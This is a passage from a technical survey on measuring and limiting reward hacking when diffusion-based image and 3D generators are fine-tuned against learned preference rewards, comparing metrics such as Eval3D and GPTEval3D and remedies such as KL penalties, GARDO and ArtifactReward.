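For the third measure, Stable-Zero123, a diffusion model that redraws an object from a new angle, receives one render and predicts the others. The score is

T = max_i (1/N) Σ_j [ 1 − d(x̂_ij, x_j) ]

where x_j is the object's real render from angle j, x̂_ij is the prediction of it from view i, d is the DreamSim distance, and N is now the number of predicted views. The angles are 90 degrees apart. Given the front of a fox, the model should predict the back of a head, so a second face there produces a large distance.

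The starting view can be the front or one side, and the better result counts. This keeps one bad prediction from counting against a good object, but it also gives a faulty object two chances to do well. If the starting view shows a confusing mixture of faces, the predicted views can show it too.

The evidence for this measure is weaker than for the first. The researchers converted each automatic score into a yes or no, using the cut-off that best matched annotators' answers about whether they saw an inconsistency. Even a useless score would then match the annotators at least as often as their more common answer occurs. Structural consistency matched them 69.2 per cent of the time, compared with 68.9 for GPT-4V, 68.0 for semantic consistency and 64.0 for the CLIP score, so its advantage is small.

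An object can do well on all three measures and still be bad. For "A squirrel dressed like Henry VIII king of England", DreamFusion scored 94.1 on geometric, 74.5 on semantic and 84.8 on structural consistency, but 1.36 out of 100 on aesthetics. When the prompt asked for a statue of a dog reading news on a phone, MVDream made a human figure. It scored 91.9, 80.0 and 79.4, because none of the three measures uses the prompt. (Eval3D has separate scores for aesthetics and match to the prompt.)

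The measures are more useful for finding faults than for ranking objects. Projecting the first two back onto the mesh produces a map that shows whether a low score comes from a second nose, a floating lump or a painted pattern. The evaluation takes about five minutes per object.

### GPTEval3D and HyperScore

*GPTEval3D* (2024) uses GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to compare two objects made for the same prompt. GPT-4V judges them on match to the prompt, 3D plausibility, texture detail, geometry detail, coherence between texture and geometry, and overall quality. *GPTEval3D* converts the results into Elo ratings, as in chess, where a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one.

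The human data behind GPTEval3D covers only 234 pairs, with three prompts for each pair of methods. In the Eval3D test, GPT-4V's agreement with people was 85.6 per cent on aesthetics but only 46.9 per cent on texture and surface, which is one of the GPTEval3D criteria. Duggal and colleagues point out that each view can look satisfactory to such a model even when the views contradict one another. GPT-4V is now old, and a current model may do better, but someone would have to test it on shape specifically.

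Zhang, Cui and colleagues trained HyperScore on the MATE-3D ratings. It extracts CLIP features from six colour renders, and a second network supplies different scoring weights for geometry, texture, match to the prompt and overall quality. Its scores correlate with the geometry ratings at 0.782, much better than any ready-made score. A simpler DINO network fine-tuned on the same ratings reached 0.739, so most of the gain probably comes from the training data.

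HyperScore was tested on new prompts but on objects from the same eight methods it was trained on, so it may partly have learned to recognise the methods. None of them optimises a preference reward, so HyperScore's accuracy on reward-hacked objects is unknown. Six colour renders also cannot settle whether a fold is real or only painted on. The human raters judged textured objects too, so convincing paint could have raised their geometry ratings.

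The ratings show that shape matters to people. Overall quality tracked geometry most closely, then texture, then match to the prompt.

### How DreamReward was first evaluated

In 2024, Ye and colleagues compared DreamReward with MVDream and four other methods on the 110 GPTEval3D prompts. One of their main metrics was Reward3D, the reward that DreamReward optimises. The table compares DreamReward only with MVDream, which is nearly the same method without the reward.

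| Measure | MVDream | DreamReward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward3D (target) | 0.246 | 2.594 |
| ImageReward | −0.541 | 1.833 |
| CLIP score | 0.243 | 0.274 |
| GPTEval3D rating | 1224 | 1480 |
| Comparisons won, judged by researchers | 375 | 478 |
| User rating, match to prompt (1–6) | 3.88 | 4.88 |
| User rating, quality (1–6) | 4.40 | 5.03 |
| User rating, consistency across views (1–6) | 5.38 | 5.30 |

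The first row shows only that the optimiser worked. The second row adds less evidence than it seems to, because Reward3D keeps 80 per cent of ImageReward's layers unchanged, so the two models probably share many errors.

Ye and colleagues justify Reward3D as a metric by showing that it ranks the five older methods in the same order as humans do. ImageReward's ranking has a correlation of 0.80 with the human one, but with five methods that means only two pairs of adjacent methods are swapped. Ranking whole methods is also easier than judging objects from one method. On MATE-3D, which has ratings of individual objects, ImageReward did better than Reward3D.

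The other rows are better evidence, and they suggest that people probably did prefer DreamReward's objects. DreamReward leads MVDream by 256 points on GPTEval3D, which corresponds to an expected win rate of about 81 per cent. It won 478 of its 550 comparisons with the five other methods, though researchers did the judging. User ratings from 30 participants, covering 20 prompts, clearly favour DreamReward on quality and match to the prompt.

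Consistency across views didn't improve, even though the annotators for Reward3D's training data had rated it. The average fell from 5.38 to 5.30, which isn't meaningful by itself. If each method received 40 ratings, which fits all the printed averages, the difference is three points in total. The study had no separate question about shape.

### DreamReward against PSD

Two years later, Leng and colleagues compared DreamReward with their own method, PSD. Both optimise objects with MVDream. DreamReward sends the reward's gradient to the object's pixels, while PSD uses the reward to rank noise samples and adjust the negative embedding. The main comparison used 200 prompts, and a separate appendix table covers geometry. In the combined table, a dash marks a result the paper doesn't report.

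| Method and reward | ImageReward | PickScore | Aesthetic score | Geometric | Semantic | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamReward, Reward3D | 1.78 | 21.40 | 6.15 | 70.39 | 70.74 | 82.83 |
| PSD, Reward3D | 1.80 | 21.49 | 6.25 | – | – | – |
| PSD, HPSv2.1 | 0.12 | 20.99 | 5.92 | 80.97 | 75.83 | 84.72 |

DreamReward has a far higher ImageReward score than PSD with HPSv2.1, but the surfaces of its objects match their colours less well. Leng and colleagues also saw more artifacts in DreamReward's objects, and they attribute the mismatch between scores and appearance to reward hacking.

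Part of the mismatch arises because ImageReward is close to DreamReward's target and not to HPSv2.1, so the comparison on that metric favors DreamReward. Its lead is much smaller on PickScore and the aesthetic score, which are more independent. On MPS, another preference model, DreamReward is slightly behind, at 10.19 against 10.26.

The second row of the table shows that the high ImageReward score comes from Reward3D itself, not from how DreamReward uses it. PSD scores 1.80 with Reward3D as its target, so if a score near 1.8 is a sign of reward hacking, PSD shows it too.

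Such a score is somewhat suspicious. In another of the paper's tests, ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 averaged 0.30 on ImageReward, and renders of optimised 3D objects are unlikely to be so much better than pictures from a good image generator. However, the prompts in that test were harder, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

DreamReward and PSD differ in both method and reward, so their geometry figures can't show which one accounts for the gap. The missing result is the geometric consistency of PSD with Reward3D. A value near 81 would point to DreamReward's pixel gradients as the cause, and a value near 70 would point to Reward3D. It would also help to measure DreamReward's objects just before and after its final steps, which use the reward alone.

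The table also omits MVDream without a reward, so we can't tell from it whether either method made the geometry worse. Duggal and colleagues' own results provide a rough baseline, with MVDream scoring 85.8 for geometric, 74.3 for semantic and 81.1 for structural consistency. Compared with that baseline, PSD is about 5 points lower on geometric consistency and DreamReward about 15 points lower, while both are slightly higher on structural consistency.

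The two papers' numbers aren't strictly comparable. Leng and colleagues report using 200 Eval3D prompts, while Duggal and colleagues list 160 for text-to-3D, and other settings may differ. On a set of 20 other prompts, Duggal and colleagues measured MVDream's geometric consistency at 89.7, so changing the prompts can move its score by about 4 points. PSD's shortfall could be due to the prompts alone. DreamReward's shortfall is harder to explain that way, and its score of 70.39 is close to the noisy Gaussian splatting method's 67.9.

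Even a real fall in G doesn't show that the shape got worse, because richer texture can produce false relief in Depth Anything's depth estimates when the surface hasn't changed. Comparing views of the surface normals for the same prompts, with and without the reward, would show whether the shape itself got worse.

The human evidence in Leng and colleagues' paper comes from a survey with 30 pairs of videos, in which participants preferred PSD to MVDream, DreamDPO and DreamReward. If the pairs were split evenly, PSD was compared with each rival on only ten. The main text lists 24 participants and the appendix 23. The difference hardly matters to the result, but it is unclear whether someone's answers were dropped. Participants rated the 3D structure separately, but the instructions mention only videos of the object, not the normals that Eval3D's annotators saw.

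One more figure in the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it. With Reward3D as the reward, PSD scores 90.63 on a question-answering test of how well the object matches the prompt, against 74.37 for DreamReward. This 16-point gain barely shows in any other score; the two methods' ImageReward scores, for example, differ by 0.02. With HPSv2.1 as the reward, PSD scores 75.70 on the same test, almost the same as DreamDPO's 75.68.

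Reward hacking is a plausible explanation but unproven. Surface and colour probably agree less well in DreamReward's objects than in MVDream's. But Ye and colleagues' raters preferred DreamReward's objects, so Reward3D may have predicted preference, as it was trained to do. That could be a success if an object will appear only in a video. But if a game has to light the object from new angles or a printer has to build it, the surface is part of the objective, and a gain in preference doesn't make up for a bad surface.

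### A clearer case, from one learning rate

Leng and colleagues' comparison of their own settings is a better example of over-optimisation, because the method and reward stay the same. They varied how strongly HPSv2.1 influenced PSD on 40 difficult prompts. Some runs applied the reward only every fifth or every second step, and the strongest run used the quadrupled learning rate mentioned earlier. The table lists the runs from weakest to strongest influence.

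| Run | HPSv2.1 (target) | ImageReward | PickScore | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVDream, no reward | 0.20 | −0.63 | 19.22 | 8.39 |
| PSD, every fifth step | 0.21 | −0.38 | 19.45 | 9.35 |
| PSD, every second step | 0.22 | −0.25 | 19.72 | 9.70 |
| PSD, every step | 0.23 | −0.25 | 19.99 | 10.12 |
| PSD, every step, learning rate × 4 | 0.24 | −0.49 | 19.85 | 9.98 |

(The paper's caption swaps the two intervals, but the running speeds show which is which.)

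This is the comparison of target and held-out rewards recommended earlier, using different settings instead of checkpoints. All three held-out scores rise with the target score until it reaches 0.22. Between 0.22 and 0.23, ImageReward stops improving while the other two keep rising. At 0.24, all three fall.

The size of the fall varies a lot across metrics. With MVDream as the baseline, the run with the higher learning rate keeps 92 per cent of the earlier gain on MPS and 82 per cent on PickScore, but only 37 per cent on ImageReward. PickScore and MPS are built on CLIP, like HPSv2.1, so they may share some of the errors that the stronger run exploited, though this is a guess.

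Even in the strongest run, all four held-out scores are better than MVDream's without the reward, so comparing only that run with MVDream would not reveal a problem. Including the weaker settings shows that a better object was available at a lower target score.

The results are uncertain because the paper gives no standard errors and reports the target scores to only two decimals. The rise from 0.23 to 0.24 could be a true gain of anywhere from almost nothing to almost 0.02. If the change in ImageReward varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error over 40 prompts would be 0.13, and the fall of 0.24 would be a little under two standard errors. PickScore and MPS fell by less, and the three scores are too closely related to count as independent evidence.

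The choice of prompts might also inflate PSD's score. Leng and colleagues picked the 40 prompts on which MVDream had the lowest PickScore. Some of those scores were probably low by chance, so a new run would score higher even if the method were no better. This effect seems small, because DreamDPO and PSD without the adjusted embedding scored 19.15 and 19.28 on the same prompts, close to MVDream's 19.22.

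The higher learning rate probably overshot the best point for the held-out rewards. Leng and colleagues also show an example with worse visual quality. They chose the lower rate, but if they used the held-out scores to make that choice, those scores are no longer an independent test of the final method.

No geometry scores have been published for these runs. Measuring all five would show whether the surface starts to degrade before or after ImageReward levels off, and so whether an image score can give early warning of worsening geometry.

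### Testing one's own objects

The most useful control is the same optimisation without the reward, run with the same prompts, random seeds, number of steps and renderer. Both runs should use the same thresholds for all three Eval3D measures, because published scores from different set-ups can differ by several points for reasons unrelated to the reward.

Smooth objects score well on geometric consistency, so a useful test is to smooth a few of the unrewarded objects slightly and measure them again. If their scores rise, a higher score for the rewarded objects doesn't prove that their shape is better. Where the score falls, the inconsistency map can help show why. Faults concentrated on printed patterns probably come from the depth estimator, while faults on folds, fingers or fur suggest that these details exist only as colour on the surface, not as shape.

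People should then see each object rotating in colour beside the same object in plain grey, lit from one side. They can count faces, limbs and floating parts, and say whether details visible in colour also appear in grey. The cameras should include views from above and below, because Eval3D's main renders all come from 15 degrees above the horizon and an optimiser may leave faults that the usual views don't show.

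## Limiting reward hacking during optimisation

When the tests in the last two sections show that a run has optimised the reward too far, there are several remedies. Some keep the generator close to its starting point, some change how it learns from each batch of images, and others change the reward. None fixes every kind of damage, so the choice depends on what has gone wrong.

### Stopping early

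Early stopping works with every optimiser and needs no extra training. A workable rule is to save checkpoints regularly, score them with two held-out rewards, and keep the last checkpoint at which both scores were still rising. Researchers can then check that checkpoint with a third held-out reward that they didn't use to choose it. They should fix the rule before the run, because otherwise it is tempting to keep the checkpoint with the most striking pictures.

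The same stopping point has to be used for every prompt, even though a generator may start to spoil its pictures of fog while its portraits are still improving. Variety also shrinks from the start, so every checkpoint has lost some of it. The rule also can't detect a bias that all the rewards share. In Shen and colleagues' long inpainting runs, four public rewards kept rising while GPT-4's ratings fell, so a rule based on those four would have stopped too late.

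### The KL penalty in practice

In practice, the KL penalty charges for the movement at each denoising step, with a weight β. If the tuned and reference models add the same noise, with standard deviation s, and d is the difference between their means, the divergence for that step is

‖d‖²/(2s²)

This is exact and needs only one extra evaluation of the reference model per step.

GRPO makes β harder to choose. It divides rewards by the group's standard deviation, so each update follows the gradient of E[r]/std − β KL, which points in the same direction as the gradient of E[r] − (β × std) KL. If HPSv2 scores within a group have a standard deviation of 0.01, a β of 0.04 acts like 0.0004 on the raw score. In the invented example near the start, a β of 0.005 was low enough for defects to dominate. The effective penalty also weakens as the images in a group become more alike, which is when the reward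 model's errors matter most.

The penalty is also uneven across denoising steps. In *UniGRPO*, Liu and colleagues point out that dividing by s² makes it very small where the sampler adds a lot of noise. With Flow-GRPO's usual noise schedule, where σ_t² is proportional to t/(1 − t), the same change in velocity is penalised 81 times as heavily at t = 0.1 as at t = 0.9. They remove this weighting and penalise the squared change in velocity equally at every step.

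The researchers compared three versions on Bagel, a model that generates both text and images. Without a penalty, the validation reward rose and then fell, and the images developed oversaturated textures. The standard KL penalty markedly lowered the training reward, but grid-like artifacts still appeared by step 250, and the researchers stopped the run. With the velocity penalty, training was stable and the textures were realistic.

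The paper shows only one run of each version, judged by reward curves and example images. The explanation also does not fully fit the result, because a penalty that is weak at the noisy early steps should mostly let layout and colour drift, but a grid is fine detail, which late steps usually add. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the velocity penalty works than for the explanation of why it works.

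### What the penalty costs

The main objection to a KL penalty is that it also restrains real improvement. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *GARDO* that the reference model is usually worse than the model one wants, so staying near it slows learning and discourages new behaviour. They tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO, once on the accuracy of text in the image and once on GenEval. In the table, GARDO is the paper's own method, and the runs with no penalty and with an ordinary KL penalty both omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

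| Target reward | Method | Steps | Target score | PickScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | untuned | – | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text accuracy | no penalty | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text accuracy | KL, β = 0.01 | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Text accuracy | GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| Text accuracy | GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 9.51 | 21.03 |
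| GenEval | untuned | – | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GenEval | no penalty | 2,000 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval | KL, β = 0.01 | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

The ordinary penalty limited reward hacking, since both held-out rewards ended slightly above the untuned model's. But it lowered text accuracy by 0.06 and the GenEval score by 0.13.

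A counting test shows that the penalty can also block real improvement. The researchers trained on prompts with one to nine objects and then asked for ten. Accuracy within the training range was 0.41 with β = 0.04, 0.56 with β = 0.01 and 0.77 with no penalty. For ten objects, it was 0.09, 0.27 and 0.28 respectively, compared with 0.01 for the untuned model. The stronger penalty therefore blocked most of the gain on ten objects. The moderate penalty reduced accuracy considerably within the training range but very little on ten objects, which supports tuning β as a response to this problem.

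Comparing runs after the same number of steps also can't show whether a penalty slows learning or blocks it. He and colleagues repeated the GenEval experiment with DiffusionNFT, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm. With β = 0.04, the GenEval score reached 0.72 after 400 steps and 0.90 after 1,200, so the penalty had mainly slowed learning. But between steps 400 and 1,200, HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and PickScore from 22.54 to 21.96. A fixed penalty can therefore delay a decline in other scores without preventing it.

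Another approach is to vary the penalty during generation. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, DiverseGRPO applies a strong penalty in the early steps, which determine the layout, and relaxes it later so that detail can improve.

### Penalising only the suspicious images

GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, keeps the KL penalty but applies it to only about 10 per cent of the images. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the target reward, then subtracts the image's average share on two auxiliary rewards, the aesthetic score and ImageReward. An image that beats 90 per cent of the batch on the target reward but only 20 and 30 per cent on the auxiliary rewards gets 0.90 − 0.25, or 0.65. The images with the largest differences receive the penalty, and the rest are trained without it.

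The method also resets the reference model to the current generator every 100 steps, or sooner if the divergence passes a threshold. To favour good images that differ from the others in their group, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group, measured with DINOv3 features.

With DiffusionNFT, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval after 400 steps, with a PickScore of 22.59 and an HPSv3 score of 12.17. The ordinary penalty scored lower on all three at both of its checkpoints. The GRPO results are less clear, because on GenEval the ordinary penalty produced higher PickScore and HPSv3 scores than GARDO, whose HPSv3 score fell below the untuned model's.

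The paper lists the aesthetic score and ImageReward among its unseen metrics, but they aren't independent, because the method uses them to choose which images to penalise. The paper also has no human study.

The comparison also doesn't show whether it matters which images are penalised. Applying a β of 0.04 to a tenth of the images gives an average of 0.004, less than half the ordinary penalty's 0.01. A uniform β of 0.004 and a penalty on a random 10 per cent of images would settle this, but the comparison includes neither control. The algorithm as printed also divides by the standard deviation, which weakens its penalty further. The diversity factor is another confounder. The distances are typically well below 1, so if the code follows the printed formula, the factor shrinks every positive advantage and leaves negative ones unchanged.

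Because GARDO resets its reference, it limits how fast the model drifts but not how far it drifts in total. A 2,000-step run has at least 20 resets, and after each one drift is measured from zero again. The text-accuracy run shows the likely result, since both held-out rewards slipped between 600 and 1,400 steps as the target reward rose.

The gate can only catch errors on which the rewards disagree. The two auxiliary rewards look like a poor choice for a run on HPSv2, because training on HPS also raised the aesthetic score in experiments by Hong et al., and ImageReward tends to rise with saturation. However, He et al. tuned FLUX.1-dev on HPSv2 and found that GARDO added fewer unwanted details than ordinary GRPO. They show these results only in charts and example pictures.

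### Anchoring the generator to real images

Data-regularised diffusion reinforcement learning (DDRL) reverses the direction of the usual KL penalty. It uses KL(p_data‖p), which averages over a fixed set of images, instead of KL(p‖p_ref), which averages over the generator's own images. Liu and colleagues describe this penalty in their survey as a guard against forgetting common patterns in real data. Apart from a constant, it is the average of −log p(x) over the data, for which the ordinary diffusion training loss is a practical substitute. DDRL is therefore similar to the safeguard that Zhang and colleagues used in 2024, when they mixed that loss into their policy gradient.

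The direction of the divergence affects how well tuning preserves variety. If two breeds of dog are equally common in both the data and the reference model, and tuning reduces one to 0.1 per cent, the usual divergence is 0.69 nats. It stays at 0.69 if the share falls to one in a million. DDRL's divergence is 2.8 nats at 0.1 per cent and 6.2 at one in a million, so the penalty keeps growing as the breed disappears.

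The same change makes DDRL penalise new defects less. If 5 per cent of the tuned model's images have a defect that never occurs in the data, KL(p_data‖p) is only −log 0.95, or 0.05 nats. The usual divergence is 0.15 nats if the reference model made the defect once in 1,000 images, and higher if the defect was rarer. DDRL also needs a suitable set of images, and pulls the generator towards their look.

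According to the survey, the experiments behind DDRL used over a million GPU-hours and 10,000 human evaluations. That is far more human evidence than most of these methods have, but the survey reports no effect sizes, so it doesn't show how much DDRL helps.

### Repairing the clipping rule

In diffusion models, GRPO's clipping restrains high-scoring images too late. As shown earlier, the cause is the term −‖d‖²/(2s²) in the log probability ratio, log w, where d is the change in the step's mean since the sampler drew the images. This term pulls the typical ratio below 1.

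In the version of the formula given in *UniGRPO*, GRPO-Guard cancels that term and multiplies the result by s. This leaves z · d, where z is the standard normal noise that the sampler drew. It has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ‖d‖ for any s. For example, if ‖d‖ is 0.02, the uncorrected log w averages −0.02 at a step with s = 0.1 and −0.5 at a step with s = 0.02, so no single limit suits both. After the correction, both steps have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The clipping limit h must then be chosen again because the correction changes the scale of the ratios.

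The correction takes almost no computation and removes a fault, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it only limits each update, and thousands of small updates can still add up to a large change in the generator. The *UniGRPO* run without a penalty seems to have used the corrected ratios, and its images still became oversaturated.

### Changing the form of the reward

Pref-GRPO, by Wang and colleagues, uses a preference model to compare the images in each group in pairs, and each image's reward is its win rate. The best evidence for this method is the control experiment described earlier, in which win rates weakened the drift towards dark images, probably by limiting the influence of outliers.

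Like DreamDPO's rankings, win rates don't remove a consistent preference for strong colour. They also take more computation when the model has to process both images together. A group of eight images needs 28 comparisons, and a group of 24, the size that He and colleagues used, needs 276.

He and colleagues suggest a change that needs less compute, which is to leave out the division by the standard deviation. Unlike win rates, this gives near-ties a small weight. In the text-accuracy run without a penalty, it raised HPSv3 from 8.11 to 8.32 and PickScore from 21.82 to 22.05, while the target fell only from 0.93 to 0.92. Both held-out rewards were still well below the untuned model's, so near-ties were at most part of the problem there. The effect might be larger for a reward such as HPSv2, where close scores are common. The change also requires retuning the learning rate and β, because HPSv2's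 raw differences are tiny compared with normalised advantages.

Kim and Sim's sharpness-aware tuning changes the gradient for methods that send one through the reward model. The idea is to improve an image's worst close neighbour instead of the image itself. Approximately, this means moving a distance ρ down the reward's slope and using the gradient from there:

∇r( x − ρ ∇r(x)/‖∇r(x)‖ )

A faint pattern that works only at exact pixel values gains little, because images with slightly different pixel values score poorly. The extra computation is roughly one more pass through the reward model, which is small compared with running the sampler.

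Flattening the reward improved held-out scores in the runs described earlier. It should help with fine noise but do little about a bias towards strong colour, because a saturated image stays saturated and keeps its high score when it is changed slightly.

### Adding a reward for clean images

Keeping the tuned model close to the starting model can't remove a defect the starting model already had, and neither can a better clipping rule. If malformed hands are common in the untuned output, the reward has to penalise them.

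Combining existing rewards helps only when one penalises flaws that another scores highly. Hong and colleagues found that adding an object detector to HPS preserved realism but did not prevent oversaturation or malformed objects. A weighted sum can also slow improvement on the main task. When He and colleagues trained with a weight of 0.8 on text accuracy and 0.1 on each of the two auxiliary rewards, text accuracy rose much more slowly than with GARDO.

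Hong and colleagues instead use their defect detector, ArtifactReward, as a second reward. As described earlier, they built it by improving the question put to a vision-language model, using about 200 labelled images. In each round, a language model studies samples of the wrong answers, explains what the question lacks and writes new versions. The versions that survive are those with the highest average of

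y log p_yes + (1 − y) log(1 − p_yes)

where y is 1 for a defective image and 0 for a clean one, and p_yes is the probability of the answer "yes". This score gives more credit for a confident correct answer, which suits a reward, since training uses the probability and not just the verdict. The final question names irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors.

The table gives WISE results for the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro, with each original reward alone and with ArtifactReward added.

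| Original reward | Realism alone | Realism with ArtifactReward | Aesthetics alone | Aesthetics with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 0.4745 | 0.6605 | 0.6530 | 0.5815 |
| Detector | 0.5170 | 0.6295 | 0.5435 | 0.5465 |
| ORM | 0.5800 | 0.6355 | 0.5975 | 0.5840 |
| HPS + detector | 0.5697 | 0.6470 | 0.6755 | 0.5880 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.5925 | 0.6450 | 0.6730 | 0.6000 |

The untuned model scored 0.5470 for realism and 0.5528 for aesthetics. Tuning with HPS and ArtifactReward raised both scores, whereas tuning with HPS alone lowered realism. Aesthetics was lower than with HPS alone, which may be partly welcome if GPT-4o had been scoring excessive colour highly. Consistency with the prompt hardly changed, from 0.4160 to 0.4255, and stayed close to the untuned model's 0.4340.

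Adding any second reward dilutes HPS, so part of the gain could come from optimising HPS less strongly. The run with HPS and the object detector is a rough control for this. It scored only 0.5697 for realism, so ArtifactReward clearly has an effect beyond dilution.

ArtifactReward may even have dominated the training. The paper doesn't give the reward weights, but in the four pairs it prints, the clean and defective images differ by 0.35 to 0.57 on ArtifactReward and by at most 0.062 on HPS. In an unweighted sum, ArtifactReward would determine which image scored higher in all four pairs. Its dominance would also explain why the five runs, which had differed by up to 0.118 in realism, ended within 0.031 of one another.

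### Can training hack the defect detector?

There is no reason to think ArtifactReward is safe to use as a training target. It scored the defective image higher in 39 of 202 test pairs, and longer training would push the generator towards images that trigger such errors. Plain scenes with few objects, or soft focus over hands and faces, would leave fewer visible defects for it to penalise.

The generator could also exploit the wording of the optimised question, which includes the instruction to "disregard any deliberate artistic styles or intentional surreal elements". The vision-language model might accept a merged human and bear if the whole picture looks like a surreal painting, so the generator could learn to make its mistakes look intentional.

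The gains on WISE suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale in Hong and colleagues' runs, since GPT-4o would probably have given such pictures lower realism scores. But they didn't train for longer to see whether the detector's score would diverge from real quality. All their benchmarks also use model judges, which may miss some of the same defects.

A direct test would be to continue training well past the original length and have people count defects at several checkpoints without knowing the detector's scores. If the score rises while the defect count stays level or grows, the generator is exploiting the detector's errors.

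It is sensible to refresh the detector during training by labelling 200 new images from the current generator, including defective ones that scored well, and optimising the question again. This takes little work, but the detector will still miss details that the underlying model can't distinguish. The old and new versions also score images differently, so a reward curve that spans a refresh can't be used to measure progress.

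### Scheduling and changing rewards in 3D

Cui and colleagues argue that averaging their four rewards for 3D objects, as in the run described earlier, lets the easiest reward dominate. Their method, OuroReward, focuses on each reward in turn.

To find the order of the rewards, the method runs five training steps on each one separately. For every pair, it measures whether the gradients point in similar directions and whether the two scores tend to change together on validation prompts. Four rewards allow only six possible cycles, so the method checks them all and keeps the most compatible, starting with the reward that agrees best with the others. The resulting order was overall quality, match to the prompt, geometry, then texture.

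During training the reward is a mixture,

R = H R_current + (1 − H) R_next

where H is the room for improvement left in the current score, from 0 to 1. When H changes by less than 0.05 between steps, training moves to the next reward. After the last one it returns to overall quality and stays there.

That rule looks wrong as printed. Tuning TRELLIS, a native 3D generator, raised the average target score by 0.81 over 150 steps. If the scores run from 0 to 10, H would fall by about 0.0005 per step, far below the limit. Unless batches vary a lot, the schedule would move quickly through all four rewards and spend most of the run on overall quality. The code may use a different rule, so anyone reproducing the method should check it.

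The reported gains are consistent, though. The table shows TRELLIS tuned with DiffusionNFT on Rank2Score, a learned 3D quality score. All the tuned runs also use Cui and colleagues' method for selecting prompts.

| Use of the four rewards | Rank2Score (target) | ImageReward | Uni3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 3.713 | 0.362 | 0.254 |
| Average | 4.374 | 0.567 | 0.258 |
| OuroReward | 4.525 | 0.678 | 0.267 |
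| OuroReward's order reversed | 4.361 | 0.501 | 0.253 |

The reversed order did slightly worse than a plain average, so alternating alone isn't enough to help. Three other orders scored between the average and OuroReward on the target. The paper doesn't report repeated runs, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

In a user study with 300 prompts and ten participants, the two versions with OuroReward and prompt selection received 97 per cent of the wins against the two ordinary reinforcement-learning runs. The study didn't include untuned TRELLIS, so it doesn't show that people preferred the tuned objects to the originals. The paper also doesn't measure the surface directly. Its geometry reward is computed from rendered views, so painted detail could still raise it.

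DreamCS (2025) addresses that problem with a reward that scores the mesh itself. The reward learns from separate collections of good and bad meshes, so it doesn't need paired objects for the same prompt. Because the score depends only on shape, a fold painted onto the surface can't raise it. But if the good and bad meshes came from different sources, the reward could learn to recognise the source, much as an image reward can learn to recognise weak generators.

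Scoring 3D data directly does not always prevent reward hacking. Uni3D measures how well a cloud of points from the object matches the prompt. When Cui and colleagues trained on it, the Uni3D score more than doubled, from 0.254 to 0.540, but two other scores barely changed. Rank2Score rose from 3.713 to 3.732, and a vision-language model's rating rose from 6.483 to 6.501. A run that optimises DreamCS's reward also needs to be checked with scorers not used as the reward, together with the grey renders and surface measures described earlier.

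### Choosing among the remedies

None of these papers compares the main kinds of remedy under equal conditions. *UniGRPO* compares two penalties with no penalty, He and colleagues compare GARDO with an ordinary penalty, and Hong and colleagues compare combinations of rewards, but each uses a different generator and different targets. It is unknown, for example, whether GARDO would beat a well-tuned velocity penalty, or whether ArtifactReward would still help much when combined with one. A fair test would give each remedy the same tuning budget and have people compare the results at equal target scores.

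Until someone does that, the type of damage is the best guide:

1. Check the saved checkpoints first. If people clearly prefer an earlier one to the untuned generator and it meets the need, stop there.
2. If a GRPO run needs to go further, correct the clipping and try three values of β, each about three times the last. Compare them at the same target score, since a stronger penalty always looks safer after the same number of steps.
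3. If the images have fine noise or grid patterns and the method uses the reward's gradient, flatten the reward or switch to a policy gradient.
4. If colour or style has drifted, add a reward that measurably disagrees with the target about that change, or replace the target. Win rates may slow the drift but won't remove its cause.
5. If objects are malformed, add a defect detector and have people count defects as training continues.
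6. If variety has fallen, mix in the ordinary training loss on a broad set of images.
7. If a 3D object looks good only in colour, add a measure of its shape and keep a different one for testing.

It is best to make one change at a time. Several of these remedies weaken the pressure on the target reward as a side effect, and if a run makes three changes at once, researchers can't tell which of them helped.
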